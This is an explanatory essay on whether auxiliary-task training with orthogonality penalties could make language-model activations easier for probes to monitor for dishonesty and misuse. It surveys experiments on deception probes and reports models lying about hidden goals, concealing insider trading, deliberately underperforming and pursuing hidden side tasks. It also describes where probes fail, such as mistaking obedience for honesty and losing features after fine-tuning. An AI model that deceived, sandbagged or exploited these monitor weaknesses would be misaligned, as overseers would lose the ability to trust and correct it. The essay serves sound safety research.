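# Can training on unrelated auxiliary tasks give AI models features that monitors can use?

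## Background: monitors, probes and auxiliary tasks

In AI safety, a monitor is a trusted system that flags particular kinds of behaviour in another, usually more powerful, AI model. Companies run monitors to catch people seeking a model's help with cyberattacks, and researchers are building others to catch models that lie to their users or sabotage their work. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) distinguishes monitors by what they read. A text monitor is a second language model that reads the first model's input and output text. An activation monitor, or probe, is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside the model while it produces its answer.

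What a probe can find in those numbers depends on how the model arranges them, which it learns during training. So developers might be able to train a model in a way that makes it easier to read. One candidate is an old machine learning technique, the auxiliary task, which is an extra task that a model learns for the sake of some side effect. In 2012, researchers showed that a classifier can get better at its main task by also learning tasks known to be unrelated to it, because it learns from them which features of the input to ignore. In that work, "unrelated" means specifically that the tasks rely on different features of the same inputs, whatever their subject matter.

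Can training on unrelated auxiliary tasks give a language model internal features that a monitor can use to detect dishonesty and other misconduct? If so, would the monitor still work on cases unlike its training examples, and after the model is trained further? Experiments so far have addressed only parts of these questions.

### Activations and features

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer reads it and adds to its values. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of language models, describes this running total (the "residual stream") as a shared memory that every layer updates. The numbers at any one point are the model's activations, and the pattern of activations that encodes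 an input is the model's representation of that input. Even the fairly small models in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) had between 2,048 and 4,096 numbers per token.

A feature is a property that the representation carries, such as a text being in French or a request concerning explosives. A single number in the list usually doesn't stand for one feature, because models represent more features than they have numbers. Zhang and colleagues explain that models fit them in by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations, nearly at right angles to the others. The linear representation hypothesis is the more general idea that concepts correspond to directions, or to small bundles of directions.

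### The linear probe

A linear probe looks for one such direction. It computes

score = w·h + b

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, which measures how far h lies along the direction w. To find w and b, researchers collect examples with known labels (lies and honest answers, say), run the model on them, save the activations, and fit the weights so that lies score high and honest answers low. The model itself does not change.

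Suppose a model had only two activations per input, and that fitting gave w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A lie with activations (3, 1) then scores 2×3 − 1×1 − 1 = 4. Here are four cases:

| Case | Truth | Activations h | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | lie | (3, 1) | 4 |
| B | lie | (1.5, 1) | 1 |
| C | honest | (1, 3) | −2 |
| D | honest | (2, 1) | 2 |

Whoever uses the probe must still pick a threshold. With a threshold of 0, the probe flags both lies but also wrongly flags D. With a threshold of 3, it raises no false alarms but misses B.

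AUROC, the usual measure of a detector's performance, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. For example, two lies (A and B) and two honest answers (C and D) form four pairs of a lie and an honest answer. If A scores higher than both C and D, and B scores higher than C but lower than D, then the lie scores higher in three of the four pairs and the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would get 1.0.

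A probe ignores any direction orthogonal to w. In the same example, (1, 2) is such a direction, because 2×1 − 1×2 = 0. Moving case B along it, from (1.5, 1) to (2.5, 3), leaves the score at 1. If that direction encoded the language of the text, the probe would give a lie in French the same score as the same lie in English.

A probe with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms, because misconduct is rare. If one conversation in a thousand is malicious, a probe that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will raise about ten false alarms for every malicious conversation.

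### Probes in use

Google has put probes into the versions of Gemini that the public uses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research behind them, which focused on requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes add little cost because they reuse activations the model already computes, whereas a text monitor as capable as the model can double the cost of running it. The team's preferred probe was nearly as accurate as a Gemini model used as a text monitor, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The team also built a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to a language model. Passing on about 8% of cases gave a lower error rate than either monitor alone, though with wide error bars. Because attacks are rare, the team weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed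 attack when setting the threshold.

Probes for misconduct by the model itself have also improved. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested them on AI agents instructed to carry out a hidden side task during ordinary work. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning. These probes were larger than linear probes and read many layers and tokens at once.

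In another of their experiments, two specially trained models used the same words to deny having a certain hidden goal, but one of them was lying. The text alone could not show which. A probe separated the two sets of activations with an AUROC of 0.995.

### Principal tasks, auxiliary tasks and fine-tuning

The principal task is the one developers want the model to do well. An auxiliary task is an extra task they train the model on for its effect on the principal task or on the model's features. For example, a network that sorts photographs of fruit by species might also learn to estimate each fruit's weight. Learning to estimate weight is useful if it improves the sorting, even if nobody ever looks at the estimates.

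Multi-task learning trains one model on several tasks together. The tasks share most of the network, and therefore a representation, and each has its own small output stage. Training reduces a combined loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. In the simplest form this is

L = L(principal) + λ·L(auxiliary)

where λ sets how much the auxiliary task counts. Both terms act on the same shared weights, so the auxiliary task alters the features that the principal task has to work with. That can hurt as well as help, if the two tasks pull the shared features in opposite directions.

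The approach grew out of early work by Yaser Abu-Mostafa on "hints", extra outputs that let a designer give a network knowledge about its subject. *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time with Backpropagation* (Caruana, 1994) extended this to sets of tasks that inform one another, and *Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) became the field's standard account. Both papers are about related tasks, which is why the 2012 result stands out.

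Language models get most of their abilities from pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token across a very large amount of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to make the model follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. LoRA, a version of fine-tuning that needs less memory and computation, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. Fine-tuning is the obvious place to introduce an auxiliary task, since developers can mix extra examples into the data or add a term to the loss. But it often happens in stages, and a later stage can disrupt what the model learned in an earlier one.

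### What makes a representation useful for monitoring

If an auxiliary task changes a model's features, the change's usefulness to a monitor depends on four things: whether a probe can detect the property being monitored, whether the probe works on new kinds of cases, whether the model uses the feature, and whether the feature survives further training. A representation can meet some of these conditions but not others.

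The first test, reading, is whether a new probe trained on the current model can detect the property. This is the easiest test to run and the easiest to pass by accident, because a probe can score well just by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a control task in which researchers give words random labels. If the probe learns those labels as easily as the real ones, its score reflects its capacity to memorise and is poor evidence of a feature in the model.

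The probe must then work on kinds of cases that its training examples did not include. Kramár and colleagues, for example, fitted a linear probe on short prompts and averaged its score over all the tokens. It missed 13.7% of short attacks but 99.1% of attacks inside very long prompts full of computer code. Averaging explains much of this, since a few malicious lines hardly change the mean of a huge document. A more elaborate probe, which also trained only on short prompts but took the highest average over any ten-token window, missed 3.0% of the long attacks. So the model's activations contained information that the simpler probe lost. Failure on new cases can come from the probe or from the representation, and retraining the model makes little sense if the probe is at fault.

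It is harder to tell whether the model uses the feature, because information can be present in the activations without affecting what the model does. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested six sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, at eight points in training on simple tasks with known answers. From the first of these points, step 1,000 of 143,000, a linear probe could read the answer from every model's activations with an AUROC of at least 0.990. The largest model's own output had an AUROC of 0.524 at that step, close to chance, and reached 0.909 only at the end of training.

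Xun then tried to change the answers by pushing the activations along the direction the probe had found. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training point, the push had no more effect than pushes of the same size in random directions. In four of the other five, all early in training, it made the answers worse.

This is good evidence that a probe can read information that the model doesn't use, and weaker evidence about how often that happens. The main results come from one family of models, and a second family gave weaker results at only two sizes. In the two largest Pythia models, the measurement noise was bigger than the largest effect that Xun saw anywhere, so a small real effect could have gone unnoticed. A single intervention at one place in the model may also miss how the model uses the information. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) ran into this problem in *Dissociating Decodability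 and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, which studies tiny models that learn to close brackets in the right order. Deleting the directions that a probe used to read how deeply the brackets were nested barely changed the models' accuracy, but other interventions suggested that the models use those directions when they look up the matching bracket.

A probe can also mix features that the model uses with features that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) analyzed the features in a truthfulness probe for a nine-billion-parameter model. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the model's output up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

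A monitor can use a feature that plays no part in causing misconduct, and Xun concludes that probes can be good at detecting behavior even where they are poor tools for changing it. But such a feature may become less reliable later. If the model does not need the feature in order to misbehave, then misconduct can occur without it, and further training can weaken or remove it without hurting the model's performance. A feature that the misconduct depends on is harder to lose. None of these experiments tests this argument directly.

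The remaining test is whether the feature stays readable as training continues, and the answer depends on the type of probe. A frozen probe stays fixed while the model trains, an updated probe is refitted during training, and a fresh probe is trained from scratch afterwards. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted linear probes for four safety-related properties on two open models, froze the probes, and then modified the models. After LoRA fine-tuning, 43% of the frozen probes lost at least 0.05 AUROC. Across all the modifications Duan tried, 57% of the probes for private information had a drop of that size, compared with 8% of those for refusals. When Duan refitted a sample of the probes on the modified models, they recovered a median of 98% of what they had lost. This means the features had mostly survived but had shifted to directions that the old probes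 didn't detect. None of this fine-tuning put pressure on the models to evade the probes, which would be a much harder test.

### Two senses of "screened"

A "screened" auxiliary task could mean two different things. The first is a task that screens out nuisance features, which means it stops a predictor from relying on them. A nuisance feature correlates with the right answer in the training data but is not part of what the probe should detect. For example, lies in a training set might happen to be longer than honest answers, and a probe could then learn to detect length. Hollinsworth and colleagues screened out nuisance features through their data, by controlling for the length of the transcripts and the number of messages in them. An auxiliary task would have to do it through training, by getting the model to keep the nuisance feature separate from the feature the probe should detect.

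The other sense concerns what the task contains. Before training on auxiliary data, developers can vet it by checking for material they don't want the model to pick up, such as bad advice or deceptive answers. A set of arithmetic problems could pass any vetting without helping to separate lying from length, and a task that separates them very well could include examples that teach the model to lie.

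## The original result: unrelated tasks in face recognition

*Exploiting Unrelated Tasks in Multi-Task Learning* (Romera Paredes, Argyriou and colleagues, 2012) uses recognising emotions in photographs of faces as its main example. A photograph of a face depends on several underlying quantities, or latent variables, such as the face's shape, the emotion and the lighting. A program that names the emotion should respond only to the emotion. It would probably learn to do this from thousands of photographs of different people, because every face shape would appear with every emotion, but it may not learn to from a few dozen. Suppose the training set has four photographs of happy people, and three of them show the same broad-faced woman. A broad face then predicts happiness in the training data, and the emotion labels give no sign that this is a coincidence.

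Identity labels help a program recognise emotions if the designer knows that emotion doesn't depend on the features that distinguish people. Recognising emotions is the principal task, and recognising people is the auxiliary one. The auxiliary task teaches the program which features differ from person to person, such as face width, and the program can then learn to avoid them when it predicts emotion. Romera Paredes and colleagues describe the effect as "essentially screening out idiosyncrasies of the data distribution".

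Two tasks are unrelated in the strict sense if they rely on different, orthogonal features of the same inputs. Recognising emotion and recognising identity can be unrelated in this sense, even though both concern faces. Recognising emotions in faces and finding spam in email don't qualify because they have no inputs in common, so learning to spot spam doesn't help a model learn which parts of a face to ignore.

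### The objective

The method uses linear predictors, which work like the linear probes described earlier. W is a table (a matrix) with one column of weights for each emotion, and V is a similar table with one column for each person. Training looks for the W and V that minimise

errors(W) + errors(V) + γ·[T(W) + T(V)] + λ‖WᵀV‖²

The first two terms measure the predictors' errors on the emotion and identity tasks. The other two encode the assumptions, and the constants γ and λ set their weights.

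T is based on the trace norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measures the matrix's size and is lower when its columns have features in common. With two tasks and two features, the trace norm is √2 (about 1.41) if both tasks put a weight of 1 on the first feature and 0 on the second. It is 2 if one task uses only the first feature and the other uses only the second. The sum of the squared weights is 2 in both cases, so an ordinary penalty on large weights would be the same. The gap widens with more tasks. The trace norm is about 2.65 for seven tasks that all use one feature, and 7 for seven tasks that each use their own.

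This part of the method comes from *Convex Multi-Task Feature Learning*, by Argyriou, Evgeniou and Pontil, who wanted related tasks to share a few features. A feature can be any direction in the space of inputs, such as a combination of pixels, not just a single input. The method learns these directions along with the weights.

The last term is the orthogonality penalty. WᵀV contains the dot product of every emotion predictor with every identity predictor, and ‖WᵀV‖² is the sum of their squares. With seven emotions and ten people, there are 70 dot products. Each is zero when the two predictors are orthogonal and grows as they put weight on the same features.

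If λ is zero, the objective splits into two separate problems, one involving only W and the other only V, so the identity labels have no effect on the emotion predictors. The auxiliary tasks influence the principal ones only through the orthogonality penalty.

Ordinary multi-task learning of this type would put all 17 predictors into one matrix and apply the trace norm to it. This connects emotion to identity, but it favors predictors that use the same features, and predictors for unrelated tasks should use different ones.

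### A worked example

Suppose each face has two measurements. Mouth muscle position, x1, is 1 for a smile and −1 otherwise, and face width, x2, is 1 for broad and −1 for narrow. In the training photographs, every broad-faced person smiles and nobody else does, so x1 always equals x2. The emotion predictor has weights w1 and w2 and should output 1 for happy and −1 for not happy.

Suppose also that an identity predictor, trained on other photographs, has already learned that width is what distinguishes people, so its weights are (0, 1). Its dot product with the emotion predictor is w2. The emotion predictor then minimises

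(w1 + w2 − 1)² + 0.1(w1² + w2²) + λw2²

The first term is the error on the training faces. The middle term is the squared trace norm, which for a single task is the sum of the squared weights. The table gives the solution for several values of λ. It also gives the score for a smiling person with a broad face, as in training, and for a smiling person with a narrow face, a combination that is not in the training data.

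| λ | Weight on muscle | Weight on width | Broad face, smiling | Narrow face, smiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.625 | 0.313 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.076 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.901 | 0.009 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Without the penalty, the predictor splits its weight evenly because neither measurement fits the training data better than the other. On the new face, their contributions cancel and the score is 0, the border between happy and not happy. With λ = 1, the score is 0.76. The fit to the training faces drops slightly, from 0.95 to 0.92, so anyone comparing the two predictors only on the training data would pick the wrong one.

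The example works only if the identity predictor learned from other photographs. If it had learned from the same ones, where muscle and width always agree, it would also have split its weight evenly, at (0.476, 0.476). The penalty would then fall equally on both measurements. With λ = 1, both of the emotion predictor's weights would shrink to about 0.39, and the smiling narrow face would still score 0. So the identity tasks have to contain some information that the emotion data lacks.

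The designer's assumption also has to be right. Suppose the auxiliary task actually depended on the mouth muscle, as recognising who is speaking might. Its predictor would have weights (1, 0), and the penalty would make the emotion predictor shift weight from the muscle to width. With λ = 1, the emotion predictor's weights become 0.076 and 0.840, and the smiling narrow face scores −0.76. This is worse than using no auxiliary task, but the training error is the same as in the successful case.

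### Finding the solution

The best directions and the best weights depend on each other, so Argyriou and colleagues learn them by alternating between two steps. They start by giving each direction a share of a fixed budget, then fit each task separately with a penalty equal to the squared weights on each direction divided by that direction's share. Next, they hold the weights fixed and reset the shares in proportion to how heavily the tasks use each direction.

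For instance, if the tasks' combined use of two directions is 3 and 1, the new shares are 0.75 and 0.25. The penalty is then 9/0.75 + 1/0.25 = 16, the lowest any split can give. Even shares would give 20. The next round penalizes weight on the less-used direction more heavily, so the tasks use it less, and directions that few tasks need tend to drop out. Argyriou and colleagues proved that their procedure reaches the best possible solution.

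Romera Paredes and colleagues also use alternating minimisation. With the identity predictors fixed, the orthogonality penalty is a plain quadratic in the emotion weights, like λw2² in the example, so it is easy to handle one group at a time. But the proof of the earlier method depends on the problem being convex, meaning roughly that the loss is shaped like a bowl, with no separate low points where training could get stuck. The orthogonality penalty can make the problem non-convex.

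A case with one emotion weight w and one identity weight v shows why the orthogonality penalty, (wv)², isn't convex. The penalty is zero at (2, 0) and (0, 2) but 1 at their midpoint, (1, 1), and a convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. Adding an ordinary penalty on size, c(w² + v²), makes the total 4c at the ends and 1 + 2c at the midpoint, so the midpoint is no longer higher once c is at least 0.5. Points further out need a larger c. The condition that Romera Paredes and colleagues give for convexity similarly requires the terms that keep the weights small to be strong enough to offset the orthogonality penalty.

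The condition that makes the problem convex, and so easier to solve, can also weaken the separation the designer wanted. In the earlier example, the two measurements always agree. If the program learns the emotion and identity predictors together from those photographs, with λ = 1, it can satisfy the penalty by using the muscle for emotion and width for identity, or the reverse, with the same loss. These two solutions are separate minima, with higher loss between them. If the size penalty is strong enough to merge them into a single minimum, that minimum lies midway between them, where both predictors split their weight evenly and the separation is gone. Real training data is rarely so perfectly ambiguous.

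Zhou, Xiao and Wu (2011) had already used orthogonality between predictors to sort documents into a tree of categories, in *Hierarchical Classification via Orthogonal Transfer*. They reasoned that the word "computer" helps to separate computer science from sport but is of little use in separating compilers from operating systems, where "parsing" helps more. So they penalised the dot product between each classifier and those above it in the tree. They also worked out when this problem is convex. With two classifiers, the product of the two size penalties must be at least the square of the penalty on their overlap. The method matched or beat the best results of the time on several text collections. All of its classifiers belong to the principal task, whereas Romera Paredes and colleagues (2012) added tasks whose answers nobody needed.

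### The three experiments

The first experiment used synthetic data, which let the researchers test the method on tasks whose true features they knew.

The second used JAFFE, a collection of photographs of posed facial expressions. Lyons, Kamachi and Gyoba describe how they made it in *Coding Facial Expressions with Gabor Wavelets (IVC Special Issue)* (2020), which they wrote in 1998. Ten Japanese women posed six basic emotions and a neutral face, three or four times each. They photographed themselves through a semi-reflective sheet, with their hair tied back and the lights arranged to illuminate their faces evenly. Romera Paredes and colleagues used 213 of these images, with the seven expressions as principal tasks and the ten identities as auxiliary tasks.

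JAFFE suits the method unusually well. Every woman posed every expression about equally often, so identity and emotion are almost independent in the full collection. Any link between them in a training set arises by chance from which images were sampled, which is more likely when the sample is small. There are 70 combinations of woman and expression, so a training set of 35 images, for example, would miss at least half of them. The photos were also evenly lit and the women's hair was tied back, which removes many other nuisance features and leaves identity, which the dataset labels, as the main one.

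In the third experiment, the principal task was to recognise signs of pain, and the auxiliary task was to recognise the patient. The data came from videos that *Painful Data* introduced, which show people with shoulder problems moving their good and bad shoulders through a range of positions. Trained coders recorded the facial muscle movements in every frame. The public part of the database has 200 videos and 48,398 coded frames. The researchers used 25 patients and tested the predictors on each one after training on the other 24.

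This is a more demanding test than JAFFE. The nearly 50,000 frames show only 25 faces, and successive frames of one video look much alike, so the number of people limits the predictor. By testing on a new patient, the researchers also measured whether the program can recognise pain in someone it has never seen, which is what a hospital would care about. A predictor that had learned only how pain looks on particular faces would fail this test.

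Romera Paredes and colleagues found that adding the unrelated tasks significantly outperformed standard multi-task learning on both synthetic and real data. The gains were larger with fewer training examples. This fits their explanation, because chance correlations between identity and emotion shrink as the sample grows, which leaves fewer of them to remove.

Ordinary multi-task learning did worse than the paper's method, even though it had the same images and the same labels for emotion and identity. So the gain can't have come from the extra labels or the extra training alone. It came from knowing that the two groups of tasks were unrelated and building that knowledge into the objective. The paper calls this "prior knowledge about which tasks are unrelated", which is more precise than the "prior knowledge about task relatedness" that some summaries credit. A designer who adds auxiliary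 tasks without that knowledge, and without a penalty to enforce it, is doing something closer to ordinary multi-task learning.

Even within face recognition, the evidence for the method is limited to experiments with linear predictors on small problems. The researchers give no statistical guarantee, such as a bound on how many images the emotion predictors need with and without the identity tasks.

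### Are emotion and identity really unrelated?

The method depends on the assumption being roughly true, and the evidence mostly supports it for faces. In *A principal component analysis of facial expressions*, Calder, Burton and colleagues (2001) broke a standard set of face photographs down into the main patterns of variation in their pixels. They found that the patterns carrying expression are "largely different" from those carrying identity, though some may overlap.

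Schwartz, O'Nell and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Classical View*, looked at the same question in neural networks. They trained one network to recognise 1,503 people and another to recognise seven facial expressions. For comparison, they trained a third on images of land and left a fourth untrained. They froze all four and fitted a linear readout, much like a probe, to the activations of each. They tested how well the readouts identified the person or the expression in a new set of photographs of 70 people, taken from a camera angle not used to train the readouts. The table gives the readouts' accuracy at the last stage before each network's output.

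| What the network learned | Expression | Identity |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 44.4% | 53.8% |
| Expression | 53.4% | 20.2% |
| Land images | 33.0% | 29.6% |
| Nothing | 16.5% | 6.1% |
| (Chance) | 14.3% | 1.4% |

The readout for expression got better through the layers of the identity network, rising from 17.6% at the first layer to 44.4% near the end. It should have got worse if the network had discarded expression as noise. Schwartz and colleagues argue that a network can't work out which parts of an image are due to the person's face without also working out which parts are due to their expression, so separating out one helps to separate out the other.

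They also measured how much the two sets of features overlap. For each layer, they compared the angles between the five main directions along which people differ and the five along which expressions differ. The two sets became more nearly orthogonal from layer to layer. Some overlap remained, especially in the network trained on land images. Emotion and identity are therefore approximately unrelated in the strict sense, even though training did not penalize overlap.

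The evidence is weaker for the claim that each task helps the other. Expression could be read with 44.4% accuracy from the network trained on identity, compared with 33.0% from a network trained on land images. But the land-image network was better than the expression network for reading identity, with 29.6% accuracy compared with 20.2%. Some of the improvement in both directions must therefore come from learning general visual features. The study also used a single network design and small grey images, and it trained the two face networks on different collections of photographs.

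*Learning Emotional-Blinded Face Representations* (2020) examined a network trained to recognise people and found information about emotion in almost all of its features. The network could still give emotion a separate direction, because "features" there means the individual numbers in the representation, and two directions can be orthogonal while both use every number, like (2, −1) and (1, 2) in the earlier probe example. The finding does rule out a network that stores emotion in a separate set of numbers.

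Whether two tasks count as unrelated can also depend on how the inputs are encoded. In the worked example, suppose the program received the muscle position and the *sum* of muscle position and width, instead of width itself. It would have the same information, and the right weights for emotion would still be (1, 0). But the identity predictor would have to subtract the first number from the second to recover the width, so its weights would be (−1, 1). The dot product of the two sets of weights is −1, so the orthogonality penalty would now penalize the correct weights. The designer therefore needs to know that emotion and identity correspond to orthogonal directions in the numbers the predictors read, as well as that they have nothing to do with each other.

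### Enforcing orthogonality in neural networks

A neural network learns the inputs to its final predictors, so training can in principle arrange those inputs to make the two groups of tasks orthogonal. Later researchers have applied parts of the 2012 method to neural networks.

The most similar method is anti-transfer learning, which is used for speech. *Anti-Transfer Learning for Task Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks for Speech Processing* (2020) considers pairs of tasks such as recognising words and recognising the speaker, where a speaker's voice can mislead a program that recognises words. The method uses a network already trained on the unwanted task. A second network then learns the principal task, with a penalty that discourages its activations from resembling those of the first. Accuracy improved in every test. As in the worked example, the features to avoid come from a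 predictor trained beforehand, possibly on other data, so the recordings for the principal task need no speaker labels.

Other methods use the same mathematics for a different purpose. *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, describes a text classifier with a separate layer for each task and a layer that all the tasks share. Its orthogonality penalty has the same form as ‖WᵀV‖², but it applies to the features that the layers produce, whereas the 2012 penalty applies to the predictors' weights. The classifier's penalty is used to separate what is specific to a task from what is common to all of them, rather than to use one task to identify what another should ignore.

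The word "unrelated" is also used more loosely. *Auxiliary Tasks in Multi-task Learning* (2018) recommends adding "seemingly unrelated" tasks that are easy to learn and take little effort to label, such as predicting global facts about a scene. The idea is that training on more tasks makes a network less likely to fit the quirks of any one of them, so it learns a richer and more robust shared representation. This may well work, but it relies on the tasks sharing features, which is the opposite of the 2012 mechanism, so evidence that such tasks help doesn't support screening out.

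Enforcing orthogonality can also do harm if the designer has wrongly judged two tasks to be unrelated. The worked example suggests that the damage could be severe, because the constraint could drive the predictor from the right feature to the wrong one. *Domain Expansion* (2026), which gives every task its own orthogonal axis in a network's representation, tests an extreme case. The researchers trained one network on five tasks and another on the same five plus a duplicate of each, so that half of the second network's ten axes were redundant. Performance on the original five stayed the same, and the researchers conclude that forcing related tasks apart does no harm.

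That conclusion is probably too broad for the 2012 method. A network that learns its own representation can satisfy the constraint without losing anything by encoding the same information twice, once along each task's axis. A linear predictor on fixed inputs can't do this unless the inputs already contain a second copy. If the only useful feature belongs to both tasks, a strong enough penalty makes the principal task's predictor rely on whatever else fits the training data. But a network could also satisfy the penalty by keeping a second copy of a nuisance feature along the principal task's axis. The emotion predictor would then still respond to the width of the face, even though the two predictors were orthogonal.

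## The argument for carrying the result over, and its closest counterpart in probes

The 2012 method trained linear predictors on fixed inputs. A linear probe on a language model's activations is also a linear predictor on fixed inputs, so the mathematics carries over to monitoring unchanged. Whether the benefit also carries over depends on how the model represents lies and what data developers have.

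Suppose developers add auxiliary tasks in the hope that a monitor will then detect dishonesty better. The argument that this will work has six premises:

1. The model has features for dishonesty that are separable from nuisance features, such as the topic or the presence of a fictional character.
2. Someone knows which tasks are unrelated to detecting dishonesty, in the strict sense, and has labels for them.
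3. Something enforces the separation, as the orthogonality penalty did in 2012.
4. Examples of dishonesty are so few, or so confounded with nuisance features, that the extra knowledge helps.
5. The features do not move in response to the monitor.
6. Whatever improves accuracy on a task also makes dishonesty easier to read from the model.

The fourth premise comes from the face experiments, where the gains were larger with fewer training images. The sixth is easy to overlook. Romera Paredes and colleagues measured how accurately their program named emotions, and did not try to read anything from inside it. Readability doesn't always track accuracy. In Xun's Pythia models, a probe could read the right answer long before the largest model gave it.

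### Three places to apply the idea

Developers could apply the idea to the probe, to the model's features or to the model's reports about itself, and each application requires different premises.

If researchers apply auxiliary training to the probe, the model stays fixed. Lie detection is then the principal task, so accuracy and readability are the same thing and the sixth premise holds. The fifth also holds until someone trains the model against the probe's score. This version is the easiest to test because only the first four premises remain in question.

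Applying it to the model's features means fine-tuning the model on extra tasks so that it represents dishonesty more distinctly. This depends on all six premises. It also lets the network satisfy a penalty in unhelpful ways, such as keeping a second copy of a nuisance feature where the probe will read it.

A model's reports are its answers to questions about its own conduct, such as whether its last reply was a lie. Developers would train the model to answer some of these questions truthfully, and the monitor would read the answers as text. This method includes nothing like an orthogonality penalty. Developers would hope that truthfulness on the trained questions carries over to others, so results from probes are little evidence for or against that carryover.

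### What deception probes pick up

A probe needs examples of lies, and the easiest way to get them is to tell a model to lie. In a well-known version of this method, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) placed each of a set of simple factual statements after an instruction to be honest and again after an instruction to be deceptive, and trained a probe to tell the two sets of activations apart. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on models that concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on tests.

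The statement is the same in both sets, so the inputs differ only in the instruction. A probe that merely recognised the instruction's wording would classify the training data perfectly. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of token. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance and the facts only 2.5%. They take this as a sign that the probes detect the intent to deceive rather than the statement's content. But the result would be much the same if each probe had learned something specific to its own instructions.

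With the default instructions, a probe on Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 0.374 on questions where the model knows the answer but has an incentive to lie. Instructions about lying under pressure raised this to 0.697. Probes trained directly on the test scenarios reached at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. So the activations contained something that separated lies from honest answers, though a probe trained within one dataset can also rely on that dataset's quirks.

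In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), lie detectors for two Llama models did much worse on lies that the models told without being instructed to, which are the lies a monitor most needs to catch. The detectors had headline AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98, but more than 90% of the lies in the test data came from models instructed to deceive. They scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on those lies and between 0.53 and 0.72 on the uninstructed ones.

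Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) tests detectors on lies that differ in the model's reason for lying and in what the lie is about. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tests several kinds of probe on four of the benchmark's scenarios. The linear probe, trained on other lies, averaged 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. It did best, at 0.84, when the model was told to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it was human. When the model falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous, the probe scored 0.13 or 0.14, depending on the layer.

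The score is too far below 0.5 to be noise. The probe ranked most pairs in the wrong order, so it must have relied on something that accompanies lies in the training data and honest answers in the test data. Probes trained within each scenario averaged 0.93, although they read the activations after a follow-up question, which may carry a clearer signal. A more flexible probe, which could use products of features, averaged 0.42, so inflexibility probably wasn't the problem.

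von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, identified some of the features responsible. They had three models play characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and compared the characters' false answers with the models' normal ones. They then placed the true and false answers after the *same* character prompt, so that the prompt no longer gave the answer away.

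They also built datasets that each put truth in conflict with one suspected nuisance feature. In the compliance test, the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, but the correct answer is given in round brackets and only the wrong answer follows the instruction. In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the conversation make the model assign a high probability to a false answer. The table gives AUROCs for five of the earlier probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

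| What the probe trained on | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.170 |
| Scenes with an honest or deceptive character | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.393 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.141 |
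| 129,776 honest and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 0.032 |

All five score well in the first column but fail the compliance test because they classify obedience as honesty. Obedience is a clear example of a nuisance feature. Models normally obey the instruction to be truthful, so truth and obedience go together in most training data. The largest dataset gave the worst compliance score, so collecting more examples of the same kind would not help.

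These failures matter for the proposal only if better features exist. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found some evidence that such features exist. They trained a probe on role-played deception in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on three other kinds of deception. The probe detected two of them poorly, with AUROCs of 0.706 on reports that conceal insider trading and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance.

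They then broke the role-play activations into their 100 main patterns of variation and searched for a small set that would transfer. Probes restricted to 8 to 15 patterns, with weights still fitted only on role-play, reached 0.929 and 0.832 on the two hard cases. The patterns the original probe had weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full set. So the role-play data contained a signal that works elsewhere, mixed with features that work only on role-play.

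However, the search used labelled examples of the deception it was later tested on, which developers may not have. Yoo and Skapars also had a language model describe each pattern and pick those that sounded general. This needed no such labels and raised the scores to 0.881 and 0.662. It is a way to get the knowledge in the second premise from descriptions of the features, but it worked much better for one kind of deception than for the other.

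### A lie probe with auxiliary tasks

The literal counterpart of the 2012 method would fit a lie probe with weights w alongside auxiliary probes for topic, role-play and prompt format, with weights v1, v2 and v3. It would minimise

errors(w) + errors(v1) + errors(v2) + errors(v3) + λ[(w·v1)² + (w·v2)² + (w·v3)²]
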